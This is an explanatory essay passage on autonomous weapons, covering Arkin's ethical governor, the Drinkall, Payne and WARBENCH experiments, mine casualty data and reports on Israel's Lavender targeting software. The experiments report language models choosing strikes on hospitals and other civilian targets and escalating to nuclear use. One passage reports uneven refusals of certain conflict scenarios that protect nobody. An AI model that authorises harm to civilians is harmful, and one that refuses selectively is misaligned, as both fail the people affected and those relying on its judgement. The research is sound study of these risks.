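The estimate helps determine how senior the person approving the strike must be. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, strikes that planners expected to kill more than thirty civilians needed approval from the Secretary of Defense. This threshold didn't determine whether a strike was lawful. A strike expected to kill 31 civilians might be lawful if it stopped a major attack, and one expected to kill two might be unlawful if the target was nearly worthless. A commander still has to compare the estimate with the military advantage. Arkin's design uses the limit L(N) for that step instead.

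### A number for guilt

The governor acts before an attack. Arkin's team designed a second component, the "ethical adaptor", to respond when an attack does more harm than the software predicted. It keeps a running total that the team calls "guilt", though they state that the robot feels nothing and that the word refers only to a variable.

After each attack the software compares the actual harm with its earlier estimate. If the harm is greater by more than a set margin, the variable rises by roughly:

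```
a × (∞ × friendly casualties
     + 1 × civilian casualties
     + 50 × civilian casualties beyond the accepted level
     + 25 × building damage beyond the accepted level)
```

The factor a is 1 for missions of low military necessity, 0.75 for medium and 0.5 for high. The full formula also has a threshold for each robot and an adjustment based on operator input. Criticism from operators or other friendly troops can also raise the total.

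The most destructive weapons have the lowest guilt thresholds. Once the robot's guilt total passes a weapon's threshold, the software switches that weapon off for the rest of the mission. At the maximum, which the team set at 100, every weapon is disabled and the robot can do only unarmed work such as reconnaissance. The total never falls during a mission unless an operator overrides it.

In the team's demonstration, an unmanned helicopter predicts no civilian harm and bombs an enemy unit. Troops on the ground then find two dead civilians, and the helicopter detects a badly damaged building. The team counts each underestimate as one unit, so the guilt variable rises by 0.75 × (2 + 50 + 25) = 57.75, which switches off the bombs. The helicopter attacks a second target with missiles, kills more civilians than predicted, and loses the use of all its weapons.

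This limits the damage if the harm estimates are wrong for a reason nobody has noticed, because the robot uses less force after one mistake and soon stops attacking. Soldiers who have just lost a friend may instead use more force. The survey linked such losses to more ethical violations.

But the variable responds only to unexpected harm. If the software had predicted the two deaths and the damage, and the governor had accepted them, the robot's own assessment would not have increased it. A soldier might feel guilty about those deaths even if he had expected them and the attack was lawful.

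The governor also adds less guilt when the mission is important. The same mistake adds 77 points on a mission of low necessity and 38.5 on one of high necessity, even though the civilian deaths and the error in the estimate are the same. The governor already accepts more harm when necessity is high, so this reduction counts necessity twice. The team calls the weights arbitrary placeholders, and different values could remove the reduction, but choosing them would be another moral decision for a person to make.

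Mistaken identity is a harder problem. If the robot mistakes two farmers for fighters and kills them, the same software may count them as fighters when it assesses the damage. The total will stay at zero until a person reports the error. Switching from bombs to a gun would not protect the next farmer it misidentifies. Psychological injuries and hidden brain damage would usually appear too late to affect the total during the mission.

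The design has no equivalent of compassion. Arkin and colleagues concede that some may consider this a serious deficit. They argue, however, that the law already contains a good deal of compassion for civilians and the wounded, so a robot that obeys it strictly shows compassion in its behaviour. This reply does not cover mercy that goes beyond the law, such as sparing a child whom a soldier could lawfully shoot. A commander could add a rule for that case only if she thought of it beforehand.

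### Can software judge proportionality?

All of this depends on the software having the right facts. *Criticizing Ethics According to Artificial Intelligence* (2024) points out that even people find it very hard to tell soldiers from civilians when fighters wear no uniform, and asks how anyone could ensure that a robot with a governor would classify them correctly. Arkin and colleagues acknowledged in 2012 that identification technology was not yet accurate enough in most situations. They assumed that better sensors, faster processing and shared data would eventually solve the problem.

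The minimum certainty T offers some protection, but only if the software's certainty estimates are reliable. If the software mistakes a man's spade for a rifle with 98 per cent certainty, a threshold of 95 per cent won't protect him.

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a prominent critic of Arkin, divides proportionality into an easy problem and a hard one. The easy problem is to reduce collateral damage by choosing the right weapon and aiming it well, and Sharkey thinks software might help with this. The hard problem is to decide whether to use lethal force at all. He sees no way for a robot to solve it and would leave that decision to an accountable human commander.

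The philosopher Peter Asaro objects to letting a machine make this judgement at all. He argues that the law of war, unlike the rules of chess, has to be interpreted in situations nobody foresaw, and that it implicitly requires a human to do this before anyone is killed.

The ICRC also reserves this judgement for people, though it accepts that machines may do some technical tasks. In discussing distinction, it remarks that certain legal assessments are hard to reduce completely to a quantitative formula. Its objection about proportionality is more practical. Both the civilian harm and the military advantage depend on when and where the weapon strikes, which the user may not know when she activates it.

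In *Lethal Autonomous Systems and the Plight of the Non-combatant*, Arkin replies to critics that a robot does not need all of a person's moral faculties and only has to obey the law better than soldiers do. He thinks this is achievable in narrow, well-defined situations, "but not soon and not easily". He regards such a robot as a humanitarian advance and suggests there might even be a moral duty to use it. He also accepts that a human must always bear responsibility for its use.

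The comparison with soldiers is a fair answer on distinction, where testers can count the mistakes both make, but it is less helpful on proportionality. In planned strikes, commanders usually judge proportionality, often with legal advice, and a survey of troops on the ground shows little about how well commanders do this. A machine's judgements would also be hard to score, because experts may disagree about whether six expected casualties were excessive.

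A stronger reply is that the governor does not have to solve Sharkey's hard problem, because a person solves it when setting the limit. Suppose a commander decides on Monday that destroying a rocket launcher would justify at most two expected civilian casualties. If a drone then searches one valley for an hour while rockets are landing on her troops, it is applying her judgement to the situation she had in mind. But if it is still searching on Thursday, when the enemy has run out of rockets, destroying a launcher may be worth much less. The software cannot detect that the limit is out of date, so it will keep using two until somebody changes it.

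Software can therefore apply a judgement about proportionality that a person has already made, as long as the reasons for it still hold. Asaro would probably still object, because nobody interprets the law for the particular people about to die. For someone who cares mainly about results, the difficulty is keeping the limit current. A communications link, a small area and a short mission would all help.

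### What the tests showed, and what came next

Arkin's team tested the governor and the adaptor in MissionLab, a robot simulator. The logic worked in the simulated scenarios. In the funeral scenario, for example, the software applied the right prohibition and blocked the attack. The team did not test whether real sensors could supply the necessary facts in smoke or in a crowded street, and did not compare the robot with soldiers, so Arkin's main hypothesis remained untested. The adaptor's design also included a review after each mission, which might have added prohibitions based on past mistakes, but in 2012 the team had not yet built it.

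Arkin acknowledged these limits, calling the work "baby-steps" and saying it was far from ready for the field. He considered an outright ban on lethal autonomous weapons premature and probably unenforceable, but supported a moratorium until the technology met international standards.

It is unclear what the US military did with the design. Arkin told the science writer Hyman that researchers hand in a finished project and "get little or no feedback". As of 2026, no army appears to have announced a weapon that uses the governor.

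*Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* (2020) reports that Arkin and a colleague, Shim, adapted the governor in 2017 for robots that assist people caring for patients with Parkinson's disease. This version monitors how patient and carer interact. It keeps the basic architecture but replaces the original constraint reasoning with a system of rules. Mistakes in this setting are less likely to kill anyone, and there is no military advantage to weigh against them.

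More recent military work also discusses proportionality for software that advises people. *Ethical Considerations for the Military Use of Artificial Intelligence in Visual Reconnaissance* (2025) describes it as weighing a detected threat against the risks of responding to it in the current situation, and says this will usually involve some form of human control.

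## Language models given targeting decisions: what the experiments found

Arkin's governor needed a person to write down how much civilian harm each target would justify. A language model, the kind of software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, has no such list. It continues text using patterns learned from a vast amount of human writing, and its developers train it further to give answers that people approve of. If an officer asks it what to strike next, its answer depends on that training. Researchers can't look up the answer in advance, so they ask the question many times and count how often the model gives each answer.

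*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (Drinkall, 2025) lists American military contracts for language models, including Thunderforge, a system meant to draft operational plans and test them in automated war games. Thunderforge has human oversight built in, so it is a decision-support system, not an autonomous weapon. In mid-2025 the Pentagon's AI office also hired OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI to develop systems for military work that includes planning and targeting.

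The experiments are even further removed from real weapons, since a model only picks "Civilian Hospital" from a written list and no weapon is launched. The list also labels the building as a hospital, which a weapon's sensors might fail to detect. The tests can therefore show what a model does once a protected person or place has been identified for it, but not whether a machine would recognise one itself.

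### Ninety simulated wars

In Drinkall's scenario, a fictional state called Oceana has just attacked its neighbour Eastland with missiles and aircraft, and four other states are deciding how to respond. Copies of a single language model play all six states. Each day, every state chooses up to three actions from a list of 30 and can also send unlimited messages. The next day's briefing includes a short summary of the consequences. A run lasts 14 days. Drinkall ran the simulation 30 times each with OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 2.5 and Meta's Llama 3.1. Newer models have replaced all three, so the results show what can happen but provide little evidence about current models.

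Half the actions on the list are strikes. Five hit military targets such as an airbase, five hit "dual-use" targets such as a bridge or power station, and five hit civilian targets. The descriptions of the civilian strikes are blunt and mention no military benefit. The one for the hospital reads "Destroys a medical complex, ending emergency care for the area", so a model that chose a civilian strike had not mistaken it for an attack on soldiers.

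Drinkall counts the civilian strikes in each run, since a commander who carried one out would violate the rule of distinction. He counts dual-use strikes separately. The law of war has no dual-use category and treats a railway station as either a military objective or not, so the second count identifies choices a lawyer would want to check.

To measure tolerance of civilian deaths, Drinkall used the American military's "non-combatant casualty value", the number of civilian deaths planners expect from a strike. The 30-death threshold for strikes in Iraq in 2003 was a limit on this value, and the limit for urban strikes in Afghanistan in 2008 was reportedly 35. Because the war in the experiment was fictional, he estimated the value for each type of target from a database of real conflicts from 2015 to 2024, averaging the deaths in the three deadliest events that clearly matched that type. The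 three hospital events killed 471, 100 and 60 people, which gives a value of 210. The values range from 5 for a bridge to 221 for a residential area.

This measure shows whether a model tends to choose the kinds of target where many civilians have died, which is less than its name suggests. An average of three of the worst cases in a decade is not what a planner would expect from a typical strike. The descriptions on the list also contained no casualty figures, so no model had the figure of 210 deaths to consider when choosing a target. The measure assigns no value to strikes on military targets, although bombing a command bunker under a city could kill hundreds. The paper's tables are also inconsistent about which targets carry the values 64 and 86.

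### How often the models chose civilian targets

| | Llama 3.1 | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs with at least one civilian strike | 67% | about 33% | 17% |
| Civilian strikes per run | 3.47 | 1.50 | 0.90 |
| Dual-use strikes per run | 17.43 | 16.83 | 14.77 |
| Average casualty value of civilian and dual-use strikes, days 1–4 | 24.9 | 13.4 | 12.5 |
| The same, days 10–14 | 37.4 | 22.0 | 23.3 |

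Llama was clearly more likely than either of the other models to strike a civilian target at least once in a run. For the number of civilian strikes, only the difference between Llama and Gemini is statistically significant. The differences in dual-use strikes could easily be due to chance.

In each run, six states could each take three actions a day for 14 days, or up to 252 actions in total. Software that took all 252, choosing at random from the list, would have hit civilian targets more than 40 times, while even Llama did so only three or four times. So something in the models' training made them avoid such strikes most of the time, though a commander needs there to be none.

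The strikes also came in clusters. The models differed a lot in how often their runs included strikes on civilians, but when such strikes occurred, every model averaged about five per run.

Civilian strikes usually came late. An average of 2.5 per cent of runs included one on each of the first four days, compared with 25 per cent on each of the last five (47 per cent for Llama). Retaliation is a plausible cause, because each state read about the others' public actions the next morning. But the experiment cannot separate retaliation from the effect of a known end date, because every briefing also stated which day of the 14 it was, and a player who knows the end is near may take bigger risks.

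Drinkall also acknowledges that offering so many strikes may have encouraged the models to use them, and that no human players took the same test, so we don't know whether officers would have done better. The models had to explain each day's choices in under 30 words, but he analysed only the choices and kept the explanations for later research. His results therefore don't show whether the models wrote about suffering or fear, or whether doing so affected their choices.

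### The regional comparison

Drinkall split the runs equally between the South China Sea, Eastern Europe and the Middle East, changing only the name of the region. The region named had no detectable effect on strikes against civilian targets. Gemini chose 1.82 times as many strikes on dual-use targets in the Middle East as in the South China Sea, and 1.56 times as many in Eastern Europe. Llama chose 1.48 times as many in Eastern Europe as in the South China Sea. GPT-4o showed a similar gap, but it was not statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

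Bridges and railways may matter less in a war at sea, which could explain this without any bias. Ten runs per model in each region may also have been too few to detect a modest bias against civilians. Because all six states had invented names, the experiment could not have detected prejudice against a particular nation or religion.

### Two earlier war games

Drinkall adapted his simulation from *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024), which put off-the-shelf models in charge of eight states and scored how far they escalated. Several models tended to escalate, to differing degrees. According to Drinkall, earlier work with this method did not measure legal or moral risk. An escalation score alone cannot show whether concern for the victims influenced the models' choices.

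*Human vs. Machine* (Lamparth, Corso and colleagues, 2024) compared language models with human experts, which Drinkall did not do. The game simulated a crisis between the United States and China, with two moves and 21 possible actions. Models and humans agreed on about half of the actions. On the rest they differed systematically, in ways that depended on the model.

The models' aggressiveness also depended on whether the researchers had them write out a discussion between the players or state a team's actions directly. In the written discussions, the simulated players hardly responded to one another, and the simulations could not reproduce the effect of the human players' backgrounds and preferences. Such a discussion is poor evidence of what drove a decision, even if a simulated player mentions casualties.

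The study's own summary of this result is more careful than later accounts, which tend to claim that models were much more aggressive than people. Both studies tested models from 2024 or earlier, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

### Nuclear crises and the missing fear

The richest record of models' stated reasons comes from Payne's (2026) *AI Arms and Influence*, in which GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games about nuclear war. On each turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. The 30 options ranged from complete surrender to strategic nuclear war. The models wrote about 780,000 words in total.

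In 95 per cent of games, at least one side reached the level of tactical nuclear use or above. This figure probably overstates how often nuclear weapons were used, because two of the options above that level only threaten a larger attack. All-out nuclear war happened three times. Gemini chose it once, and GPT-5.2 reached it twice by accident, when a rule that randomly worsens some moves turned a lesser choice into the worst one. No model picked any of the eight options for conceding something, even when it was losing.

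Payne finds that Claude and Gemini typically discussed nuclear weapons purely as a way to show resolve or regain lost ground. Gemini threatened to launch against the other side's population centres. GPT-5.2 was a partial exception. It never expressed horror, but it repeatedly wrote that it would strike only military targets and avoid cities.

How much those words affected its choices depended on whether the game had a deadline. Without one, GPT-5.2 reached the nuclear-use level in 17 per cent of games and held back even when it was losing. With a deadline, it reached that level in every game. Its stated concern for civilians then limited which targets it chose, but did not stop it from using nuclear weapons. In one game it ordered several "strictly limited" tactical strikes, and the accident rule turned them into an attack on the enemy's capital and population centres.

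One explanation Payne considers is that the models lack fear. Intense fear shaped what Kennedy and Khrushchev did in 1962, and the taboo on nuclear weapons may rest partly on images of Hiroshima. A frightened president may be more likely to hold fire, which complicates Heller and Arkin's case for fearless machines. However, Payne found only that the models' text lacked expressions of horror, and a model could easily produce them without acting any differently.

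The rules also encouraged escalation. A side gained territory by escalating further than its opponent, and won the game if it gained enough. Combat wore down both armies, but civilian deaths carried no penalty. In one scenario, the models were told that whoever hesitated faced "total annihilation". But the rules can't fully explain the escalation, because two copies of GPT-5.2 played one 40-turn game under them without going beyond nuclear signalling.

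The percentages are rough because they come from only 21 games. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) has since extended this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and to arms control.

### Tests of the law of war

Models mostly refuse when researchers openly ask for something illegal. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) describes an experiment that gave eight models 322 requests to violate the law of war, for example by giving advice on targeting civilians. Most of the models refused more than 90 per cent of the time, and some, including GPT-4o, refused more than 98 per cent of the time.

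The same model, GPT-4o, struck civilian targets in a third of Drinkall's runs, but the two results conflict less than they seem to. An average of 1.5 civilian strikes out of as many as 252 actions is also a rate of about 1 per cent. A model that gets nearly every decision right will still do something terrible in a long war, because it makes so many decisions. The requests in the refusal test were also obvious, whereas in the simulation nobody asked for a war crime and it was only one of the listed options.

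In *WARBENCH*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on harder cases. They drew 136 scenarios from real conflicts since 1945, removed the names, and asked nine models to recommend a course of action. Many scenarios contained a legal trap, such as human shields or a military target beside a hospital.

| Model | Scenarios refused | Recommendations that complied with the law | Legal constraints identified |
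|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 8.1% | 92.0% | 90.4% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18.4% | 88.5% | 84.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 10.3% | 85.0% | 82.5% |
| Three large open models | 2.9–5.1% | 75.6–82.2% | 70.1–78.3% |
| Three small models | 0.7–1.5% | 31.0–38.5% | 25.4–30.2% |

Even the best-scoring models committed about one violation for every twelve legal constraints they faced. Disproportionate force made up 38 per cent of all violations and attacks on protected sites 27 per cent. The leading models mostly erred on difficult questions of proportionality, while the small ones often authorised strikes on hospitals without mentioning that hospitals are protected.

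How often a model refused did not indicate how well it applied the law. GPT-5.4 Pro refused more than twice as often as Claude, and its answers complied less well with the law when it did respond. The three commercial models refused scenarios linked to the Arab–Israeli conflict, but no model refused any scenario set in the former Soviet Union, where the violence was comparable. This looks like caution about a sensitive subject, and it would protect nobody if the officer asked another model instead.

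The scores warrant some caution. Three of the tested models (Claude and GPT-5.4 Pro among them) also marked the answers, including their own. They followed checklists written by military lawyers, which limits the room for favouritism. But a proportionality checklist requires someone to decide beforehand what counts as excessive, much as the commander does in Arkin's design. The test also had no human baseline, so 92 per cent might be better or worse than a tired legal adviser would score.

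The small models are closer to what a weapon could carry if it had to work without a communications link. Li and colleagues ran them on a gaming laptop, where a decision took about half a minute. Compressing the models cut the decision time to 17 to 20 seconds, still far above the five seconds the test allowed, and reduced legal compliance to between 7.5 and 14.5 per cent.

### Why a model recommends the harmful option

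Three explanations are possible, and each calls for a different remedy. The models may give little weight to human harm. The simulations may reward harm or leave it out of the score. Or the models may be imitating what people have written about war, which includes much detached analysis of nuclear strikes and many accounts of armies bombing hospitals.

The models may give weight to civilian lives but let pressure easily override it. This is more plausible than a complete lack of regard, because Drinkall's models avoided civilian targets far more than chance would predict, most models refuse openly illegal requests, and GPT-5.2 tried to spare cities when nothing in the score rewarded it. Li and colleagues infer instead that violations come mainly from failing to notice the law, because models that identified more of the legal constraints also complied more often. That inference is shaky, because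 larger models do better at most things, so model size could explain both results. Failing to notice the law also can't explain Drinkall's results, where the word "hospital" was in the name of the option.

Framing affects how the models behave. GPT-5.2 acted very differently under a deadline, and changing the procedure changed how aggressive the models were in the game about China. Framing affects people too. Emery, whom Drinkall cites, suggests that abstract computer war games make escalation more likely because they hide its moral consequences.

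Imitation is the hardest explanation to rule out. Payne notes that Cold War strategists often wrote about tactical nuclear weapons as usable, and his models wrote about them in much the same way. Drinkall's prompt described Oceana as an ambitious aggressor ready to escalate. A model asked to play such a state may describe what that state would do rather than advise what a commander should do. But Payne's three models behaved very differently despite having the same roles and prompts, so imitation would have to work differently in each.

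A fairly simple experiment could separate the explanations. Researchers would ask a model to choose between two strikes that would damage the enemy equally and earn the same score, one expected to kill nobody and the other 200 civilians. They would then present the same choice without a war, with an engineer who must open one of two floodgates. Opening either gate would save a dam, but opening one of them would drown 200 villagers.

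| Cause of the harmful choices | Two equally useful strikes | Two equally useful floodgates |
|---|---|---|
| No regard for human harm | The deadly option about half the time | About half the time |
| A score that rewards escalation | Almost never, since it earns nothing extra | Almost never |
| Imitation of writing about war | Sometimes | Almost never |

Real results would probably be mixed. The order of the options would have to vary, since models may tend to choose whichever comes first. Raising the score for the deadly strike step by step would show how large an advantage outweighs the 200 in a model's choice. Officers and military lawyers should face the same choices to provide a baseline, which most of these studies lack.

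Payne's design also allows a direct test of whether a model's stated concern for civilians affects its choices. His software passes each model's written assessment to the stage where the model chooses an action. A researcher could delete every sentence about civilians from that assessment and run the choice again. If GPT-5.2 still avoided the cities, the deleted sentences were not the reason it had avoided them.

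## Anti-personnel mines: the long record of a weapon set off by human presence

The language models in the war games had a written label showing which building was a hospital, while an anti-personnel mine has only a fuse that reacts to a body. The mine is far cruder than the software discussed so far, but armies and rebels have used it in dozens of wars, so there is a long record of the people it has hurt.

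### What the fuse detects

The ICRC calls mines "unsophisticated" autonomous weapons because they fit its definition. A soldier arms the mine and leaves, and it explodes later in response to weight on a pressure plate, a pull on a tripwire or a nearby body. The target profile may amount to "anything heavier than eight kilograms", which includes nearly every child old enough to walk.

An anti-personnel mine triggered by pressure reacts in the same way to an enemy scout, a medic, a deaf farmer and a soldier coming over to surrender. The law of war protects the last three, but the fuse detects none of the facts that entitle them to protection.

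The 1997 Mine Ban Treaty defines an anti-personnel mine as one designed to be set off by a person's presence. The American Claymore, which sprays steel balls in one direction, is therefore banned if a tripwire fires it, but not if a soldier watching the path fires it by hand. Because the ban depends on whether a person chooses when the weapon fires, it is perhaps the closest thing in existing law to a ban on a form of autonomy.

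The International Campaign to Ban Landmines' *Landmine Monitor 2025* (2025) describes mines as inherently indiscriminate because nobody can deploy one to target a specific person. That describes how mines work well, but the legal test is whether an attacker can direct a weapon at a specific military objective. An army that mines the approach to its own trench and keeps civilians out can argue that its mines meet this test. States outside the ban rely on such arguments.

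### What the casualty figures count

The Campaign, a network of organisations that shared the 1997 Nobel Peace Prize, publishes the *Landmine Monitor* every year. The latest edition, published on 24 November 2026, covers 2025. The 2025 figures below come from the Los Angeles Times' *Global land mine casualties hit a 5-year high* (2026), Arab News' *Children made up half of civilian mine casualties in 2025, report says* (2026) and The Insider's *Число жертв мин достигло максимума в мире за пять лет* (2026). The earlier figures come from the Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Landmine Monitor 2025 Major Findings* (2025).

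| | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Killed or injured | 6,279 | 6,929 |
| Killed | 1,945 | 1,955 |
| Civilians, as a share of casualties whose status is known | 90% | 84% |
| Children, as a share of civilian casualties whose age is known | 46% | about 50% |
| Casualties in Myanmar | 2,029 | 1,891 |
| Casualties in Syria | 1,015 | 1,602 |
| Casualties from improvised mines | 2,077 | 1,530 |

The totals include people hurt by shells, grenades and cluster munitions that failed to explode when fired. Those are not autonomous weapons. In 2024, manufactured anti-personnel mines caused 1,540 casualties, and together with improvised mines they account for 58 per cent of the total. That share slightly overstates the casualties from mines that people set off, because vehicles set off some improvised mines.

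The true total is probably higher. The Monitor's researchers collect public information and do not report from war zones. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *So viele Opfer durch Landminen wie seit 2020 nicht mehr* (2026) notes that many deaths and injuries are never recorded. Ages are often missing too. The Monitor counted 5,385 civilian casualties in 2024, but the published percentages imply that it knew the ages of only about 3,700.

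Casualty records probably omit soldiers more often than civilians, because armies at war rarely publish their losses. The Monitor recorded only 275 casualties in Ukraine in 2025, which can hardly include most of the soldiers hurt on such a heavily mined front. The figures may therefore understate the number of civilians injured by mines while overstating the civilian share of all casualties.

Databases that record only deaths would miss about seven in ten of the 2025 casualties. The Landmine and Cluster Munition Monitor's *Preliminary Casualty Data* (2026) warns that such databases hide a growing population of survivors. Drinkall's casualty values for the war games were averages of deaths, so they also leave out survivors.

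The 84 per cent figure mostly reflects who walks through mined areas, so it should not be read as the mine's error rate. A fuse does not distinguish soldiers from civilians. On an active front line, mines will mainly hit soldiers, but ten years later, mines left in the same field will hit farmers and their children. The arithmetic is the same as in the checkpoint example, except that the mine acts as a classifier that flags every person who passes.

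### Why the same blast hurts a child more

Children account for so many casualties partly because they play outdoors, tend animals and go with relatives to the fields. They are more likely than adults to pick up an explosive, sometimes because they take it for a toy. They are also a large part of the population in some of the worst-affected countries, such as Afghanistan, where about half of all people are under 18.

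Children's injuries also tend to be worse. An adult who steps on a small blast mine typically loses a foot or part of a leg. A six-year-old's belly and chest are much closer to the ground, so the same explosion is more likely to reach vital organs. A child who picks up a device usually holds it near the face.

Blood loss is also more dangerous for children. A child weighing 20 kilograms has about 1.5 litres of blood, compared with roughly 5 litres in an adult. Losing 600 millilitres would take 12 per cent of the adult's blood but 40 per cent of the child's, which can kill without quick treatment.

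A child who loses a leg outgrows one artificial leg after another, and may need further surgery because the bone can grow faster than the skin over it. Software that estimated harm only by counting casualties would treat the child's injury the same as an adult's.

### Fences and timers

States first tried to make mines safer for civilians by restricting their use. In 1980 they adopted a protocol on mines under the convention through which they now discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva. In a town with no fighting under way or about to start, forces could lay mines by hand only near a military objective or with measures to protect civilians, such as signs, sentries or fences. They also had to record the locations of minefields they had planned in advance.

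There is little direct evidence that these rules reduced casualties. They did not apply to civil wars, and fighters in civil wars, in countries such as Cambodia, Angola and Mozambique, laid most of the mines that later caused an international outcry.

In 1996 states amended the protocol to cover civil wars and to ban anti-personnel mines that metal detectors cannot find. The amended protocol requires armies to keep ordinary anti-personnel mines inside a marked, guarded area with a fence or similar barrier, or to use mines that destroy themselves. Out of every 1,000 self-destructing mines, no more than 100 may remain intact after 30 days, and no more than one may still work after 120 days. Anti-personnel mines scattered by aircraft or artillery must always meet this standard.

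In theory, the timer greatly reduces civilian injuries. Suppose an army lays 10,000 mines, and each has a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of injuring a civilian. If the mines stay active for 30 years, they will injure about 300 civilians. If they only just meet the 1996 standard, the expected number is between one and two, with more than half of that risk in the first month. American governments have at times used similar reasoning to justify keeping self-destructing mines while giving up long-lived ones.

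The calculation assumes that the timers work as well in mud and frost as the standard requires, and that the risk stays the same from month to month. If a town's residents flee across the minefield in the first week, a 30-day timer will not protect them.

Fences are harder to rely on. People take the wire and posts, signs fall down, and a retreating army leaves its guard positions to the enemy. The protocol excuses a force from guarding and fencing a minefield if enemy action has driven it from the area and it can no longer do so.

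Nobody can easily measure what the 1996 rules achieved, because they took effect in December 1998 and the ban followed three months later.

### The ban and its results

The Mine Ban Treaty prohibits its members from using, making, stockpiling or transferring anti-personnel mines. Members have four years to destroy their stocks and ten to clear the mines from their land, and those able to help survivors must do so.

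The strongest evidence of success is the number of mines destroyed. According to the 2025 edition of the *Monitor*, 94 member states had finished destroying their stocks, a total of more than 55 million mines. Those mines can no longer injure anyone, though armies might never have laid most of them. Members also destroyed at least 105,640 mines while clearing and surveying land in 2024. Clearance has been slow. Of the 32 countries with a current clearance deadline, 26 had been clearing mines for twenty years or more.

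Evidence about casualties is weaker. Recorded casualties fell from more than 9,000 in 1999 to under 4,000 in 2013, even though reporting improved. The ban probably contributed, but several wars also ended and demining expanded. Casualties have risen since, with large swings from year to year.

The number of people hurt by manufactured anti-personnel mines tripled between 2020 and 2024. According to Mines Action Canada's *New report findings lead Nobel Peace Laureate to call for the defense* (2025), the overall rise in 2024 came largely from conflict-affected countries, especially ones outside the treaty such as Myanmar and Syria. Burma News International reports that anti-personnel mines caused two-thirds of Myanmar's casualties that year. This pattern fits the claim that the ban works where states accept it, but governments fighting civil wars may be less willing to join, so comparing members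 with non-members could overstate the treaty's effect.

The ban has had the least effect on armed groups that build their own mines. They used anti-personnel mines in ten member states during the period the 2025 edition covered.

### Five states leave

No country had left the treaty until December 2025, when the withdrawals of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania took effect. Finland followed in January 2026 and Poland in February. All five cited the threat from Russia or the "security situation in our region", as quoted by the Los Angeles Times. Lebanon has since joined, bringing the membership to 162.

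The National's *Landmine casualties hit five-year high as refugees return to Syria* (2026) reports that Poland intends to buy almost 15 million anti-personnel mines from domestic manufacturers, and that Finland plans to start producing a million in 2028. Polish officials have said the country might lay the mines along its borders and export some to allies.

Ukraine instead told the United Nations that it was suspending the treaty. The treaty does not provide for suspension, and a member that gives notice of withdrawal while at war remains bound until the war ends. The Monitor therefore considers Ukraine's move unlawful. Ukraine has been producing and using anti-personnel mines, including some that it 3D-prints or drops from drones.

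Tamar Gabelnick, who directs the Campaign, doubts that mines are much use in a war dominated by drones and thinks the five governments want to show voters they are doing something. Mines cannot stop drones, but they can still slow infantry, which a small country with a long border has good reason to want. A better question is how much anti-personnel mines add to anti-vehicle mines and hand-fired Claymores, which the ban never prohibited.

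The five states are still bound by the 1996 rules on fences and timers. If they lay mines and publish reliable records, researchers may finally be able to judge those rules separately from the ban.

### How far the comparison goes

A person who lays a mine, like one who launches an autonomous munition, does not know who will set it off. But the two weapons differ in several ways that affect which lessons from mines apply to autonomous munitions.

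| | Anti-personnel mine | Mobile autonomous weapon |
|---|---|---|
| What it can detect | Weight, contact or nearness | Possibly clothing, posture and weapons |
| How long it stays active | Often decades | Often hours, depending on fuel or battery |
| Whether anyone can call it off | No, except by clearing it | Yes, if the link works and someone is watching |
| Where it strikes | Where someone laid it | Wherever it finds a match |

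The first difference is clearly an advantage of the newer weapon. A mine that needed 40 kilograms of pressure would spare small children but still kill farmers, whereas a camera might recognise that a farmer is carrying a hoe. The casualty record for mines therefore cannot show how often a weapon with good sensors would hit civilians. It does show what happens when a sensor cannot detect the difference that matters, and a camera may be unable to detect that a man lying still is wounded.

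Most mobile autonomous weapons also endanger people for less time than mines do. In Humanity & Inclusion's *Civilian Casualties Remain Alarmingly High as Use of Landmines Spreads*, a member of the organisation says that a large part of the recorded victims are hurt long after the fighting has ended. A munition that runs out of fuel after two hours cannot seek out targets decades later, though it may lie in a field as an unexploded bomb. An automatic gun that guards a border for years is much closer to a minefield. The lesson that a weapon should switch itself off by a fixed time is easy to apply to autonomous weapons.

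Mobility, however, can make an autonomous weapon more dangerous than a mine. Villagers can learn where a minefield is and walk round it. Suppose ten of them still cross it each week, each with a 1 in 100 chance of setting off a mine. On average, one person is injured every ten weeks. Suppose instead that a munition flies over the same village, observes all 300 residents in an hour, spares 99 per cent of them and strikes the other three. Signs, fences and school lessons about dangerous ground would not have protected those three people.

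The ICRC points out that states banned mines only after the harm had become obvious, but banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had widely used them. It wants a similar early ban on autonomous weapons that target people. The laser ban may have been easier because armies had less to give up. The recent withdrawals from the mine ban suggest that support for a ban weakens when a state thinks the weapon might help it survive an invasion.

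Enforcement would be harder as well. An expert can usually tell from a mine's fuse what sets it off, and a victim's injuries are often evidence that someone laid one. But two drones can be physically identical even if only one has software that requires a person's approval to strike. After a strike, the wreckage may not show which kind was used.

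## Target lists drawn up by software: whether human approval supplies the missing judgement

An army could respond to most of the failures described so far by having a person approve every strike. Software proposes a target, and someone who can recognise a frightened mother or a surrendering soldier decides whether to attack. Such decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, but their use in recent wars gives some evidence about whether human approval catches a machine's mistakes.

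### Lavender, according to Israeli officers

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published *‘Lavender’*, the journalist Yuval Abraham's investigation of targeting software that the Israeli military reportedly used in Gaza. According to Dawn's *Israeli officers say AI permitted killing 15-20 civilians* (2024), his sources were six intelligence officers who had been directly involved in using AI to generate targets during the war. They said that the software, Lavender, marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that the army relied on it almost completely in the first weeks.

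During that period, officers could adopt the software's list without thoroughly checking why it had marked someone or looking at the raw intelligence. One officer described spending about 20 seconds on each target before authorising a bombing, just to make sure the target was male (reprinted in Longreads, 2024). The officers also said the army permitted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior Hamas member Lavender marked, and on several occasions more than 100 for a senior commander.

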